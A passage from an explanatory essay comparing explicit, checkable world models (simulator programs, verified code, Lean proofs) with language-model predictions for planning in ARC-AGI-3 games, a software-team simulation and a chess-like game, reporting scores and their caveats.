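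A follow-up used the newer gpt-5.6-sol. At extra high effort, the verification agent completed all 183 levels and scored 99.0, while the text agent left five levels unsolved and scored 92.3. At maximum effort, both completed every level, with the verification agent scoring 98.8 and the text agent 96.0. The text agent needed 10,111 actions, 41% fewer than the human baseline of 17,135, and the verification agent needed 7,758. So the strongest model could finish these games efficiently without having to maintain a simulator, though it still scored slightly higher with one.

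Single runs can be misleading. In one game, the verification agent scored 4.8 with gpt-5.5 at extra high effort, but 85.9 or more in two other settings. The design doesn't isolate the effect of checking, because the verification agent also received a fixed format and ready-made tools. The games were public before gpt-5.5 and gpt-5.6-sol came out, so they may have been in the models' training data.

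Results on other games are hard to compare with these. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on games that the benchmark's organisers keep private. But the set-up can change scores a lot. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official set-up, which discarded its reasoning after every action, and 38.3% when OpenAI ran it with settings that kept the reasoning.

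### Planning with a program or with predictions

The clearest gain from an explicit model comes from a much smaller experiment. Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026), in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, simulated a software team that ships features while bugs and technical debt (shortcuts that someone has to fix later) build up. A language model translated the rules from words into a program, which the researchers accepted only if it ran without breaking stated conditions.

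A planner then used the program to try every sequence of three actions, took the best first action in the real simulation, and repeated this for 12 steps. The final score was the number of features shipped minus the bugs and half the debt.

| How the planner looks ahead | Score | Time for all 12 steps |
|---|---|---|
| With the true simulation | 7.5 | Under 0.01 seconds |
| With the program | 7.5 | 0.03 seconds |
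| No lookahead, simple rule of thumb | 5.0 | Under 0.01 seconds |
| No lookahead, random actions | 3.8 | |
| With a language model's predictions | 0.0 | 86 seconds |

The program matched the true simulation because it made the same predictions. The language model predicted only about 40% of test steps correctly, so it would get two steps in a row right about 16% of the time (0.4²). Planning with its predictions worked worse than acting at random.

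The score of 0.0 is weak evidence about the best language models, however, because the experiment used a small model that runs on a laptop. The model was so slow that the planner could look only two steps ahead, and when the model's reply was unreadable, the planner treated the action as having no effect. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* cites language models that were trained to predict text-based environments and get about 99% of single steps right. At that rate, if errors were independent, a model would get two steps in a row right 98% of the time and 20 steps 82% of the time. The program would still be faster and would not lose accuracy on longer plans.

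The program also had an advantage because its author received the rules. When Schwoebel and colleagues withheld them and supplied 1,000 recorded steps instead, the programs got only 43% of the test cases right, and a small neural network trained on the same steps got 40%. When the quantities in the simulation were ten times as large, the programs' score stayed at 43% but the network's fell to zero. Larger language models did no better, apparently because random actions rarely produced enough debt to show how debt causes bugs. Even with the rules supplied, accuracy fell from 100% with four interacting rules to 53% with eight and 15% with sixteen. Stronger models could probably handle more rules, and writing many small programs, as PoE-World does, is another way to avoid this problem.

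### How an accurate program can lose

A program can pass every test on recorded steps and still be bad for planning. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) shows this with a chess-like game on a five-by-five board. A player wins by capturing the opponent's general. If neither has done so after 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins.

Random players usually blunder long before the limit, so the piece-count rule decides only about 2.5% of their games. Good players protect their generals, so the rule decides about half of their games. A program without the rule can therefore correctly predict every step in a sample of random games. But a planner that uses this program predicts a draw at the limit however many pieces each side has, so it does not play to finish with more.

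Aguilar Martín measured the effect of omitting the rule by testing a hand-written program without it. The program was right about more than 98% of the positions its planner considered, but it scored 40.4% against an opponent that had the rule, counting draws as half a win. Two players with the full rules scored about 50% against each other. Language models given incomplete rules wrote programs with the same fault, and the programs that passed the test on random games lost by an even larger margin.

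If a rule shows up in a fraction r of random games, the chance that N of them all miss it is (1 − r)^N, so the expected damage is

danger = (loss in win rate from the missing rule) × (1 − r)^N.

With r = 0.025 and 40 test games, the chance of missing the rule is about 36%. With 200 games it is under 1%. More testing would therefore expose this fault, but it would still miss a rule that appears in one random game in 10,000. Finding the fault also doesn't ensure that the language model can fix it. The models could translate stated rules into code, but they never inferred the missing rule, even when given extra examples in several different ways.

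A better test uses games between competent players. In another game, which Aguilar Martín designed for the purpose, a faulty program passed 2,000 random games without error and then lost every real match. Replacing one of the random games with a good player's game exposed the fault. The robot arm described earlier had a similar problem, since its recorded movements rarely reached the elbow's limit.

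A model can also be useful while making many errors. In *Mind-Studio* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote one complete program for Montezuma's Revenge. For actions chosen by the planner, another language model, the program predicted the player's exact position eight frames later only 48.7% of the time. The planner still reached five of eight goals in the game, although it could return to a saved position when it got stuck. Accuracy on individual steps is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the whole system's performance.

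### Proving that something can't be done

Explicit rules can also support conclusions that no amount of successful play would establish. *Algebraic World Model* (Pan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that learns the rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game as Python code, simplifies them and translates them into Lean. Other agents with access to code have matched its score of 99.9 on the public games, but its ability to prove that a level is impossible is more unusual.

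The researchers made two such levels by setting the budget just below the cheapest winning cost. In one, the cheapest win costs 19 and the budget is 18. To prove that nobody can win, the agent gives every state w a number V(w) that satisfies

V(w) ≤ cost of the action + V(next state)

for every legal action, and is zero or less at the goal. V can then fall by no more than the player spends, so every win costs at least V at the start. If that number is 19, a budget of 18 is not enough, whatever the player tries.

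The new agent produced valid Lean proofs in all six runs, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, working with ordinary coding tools, produced none in twelve. This comparison is uneven because only the new agent had a template and a procedure for writing Lean proofs. The new agent also gave the right minimum cost in four of six runs, compared with one of six for Opus 5.5 and none for Astra.

Both wrong answers came from valid proofs that relied on incorrect rules. In one case the agent hadn't learned that a block can collect fuel by growing onto it, so it proved a minimum of 20 instead of 19. Once the researchers told the agent that a win below its minimum existed, it found the faulty rule in both cases and proved the correct minimum.

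Pan and colleagues also tested whether the explicit structure helps a reader find mistakes. They put one wrong rule into a correct model of the first level and asked Claude Opus 5.5 to find a move the model predicted wrongly. With the model, its proof and access to the game, Claude succeeded in 16 of 42 attempts. With a list of the rules the proof relied on, it succeeded in 29, almost as often as when the researchers told it which rule was wrong (30). This is direct evidence that an AI reader can catch more errors with a well-organised trace, though the game was small and Claude could test its suspicions by playing it.

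### When structure pays, and whether the advantage lasts

Explicit structure helps most when data is scarce, exact simulation is fast and something can check the rules. DeepProbLog and PoE-World had an advantage when data was scarce, as did the program for the software team, which needed no examples because somebody could state the rules. Fast simulation matters because planning requires many simulated steps. The program simulated about 15,000 steps a second, while the language model took about three seconds per step. Stockfish and proof-search systems rely on the same kind of speed. Without checks, a program can hurt performance more than it helps, as it did for the agents with gpt-5.5.

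It is less clear whether the advantage shrinks as language models improve. In Rodionov's experiments, the verification agent led the text agent by 5.0 and 13.1 points with gpt-5.4, by 6.8 and 2.3 with gpt-5.5, and by 6.6 and 2.8 with gpt-5.6-sol. The lead was smaller at the highest effort with both newer models, but scores cannot exceed 100, so some narrowing was inevitable. As a share of the points left to gain, verification helped more with the newest model. At extra high effort, it reduced the shortfall from 100 from 7.7 points to 1.0 with gpt-5.6-sol, but only from 27.5 to 25.2 with gpt-5.5. Each setting was run only once, so neither pattern is reliable.

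The strongest evidence that the advantage of explicit structure is shrinking comes from GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 99.9% on the non-public games when it could keep its internal reasoning between actions, even though it was not required to maintain a simulator. It scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes.

Those notes were partly symbolic. Astra invented a compact notation for objects, rules and plans, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of moves. Strong models may therefore keep using explicit structure when it helps, even if people don't impose it. But Astra's higher score came from reasoning that nobody outside OpenAI can read, and even its notes don't determine its moves the way the car's rule determines whether it stops.
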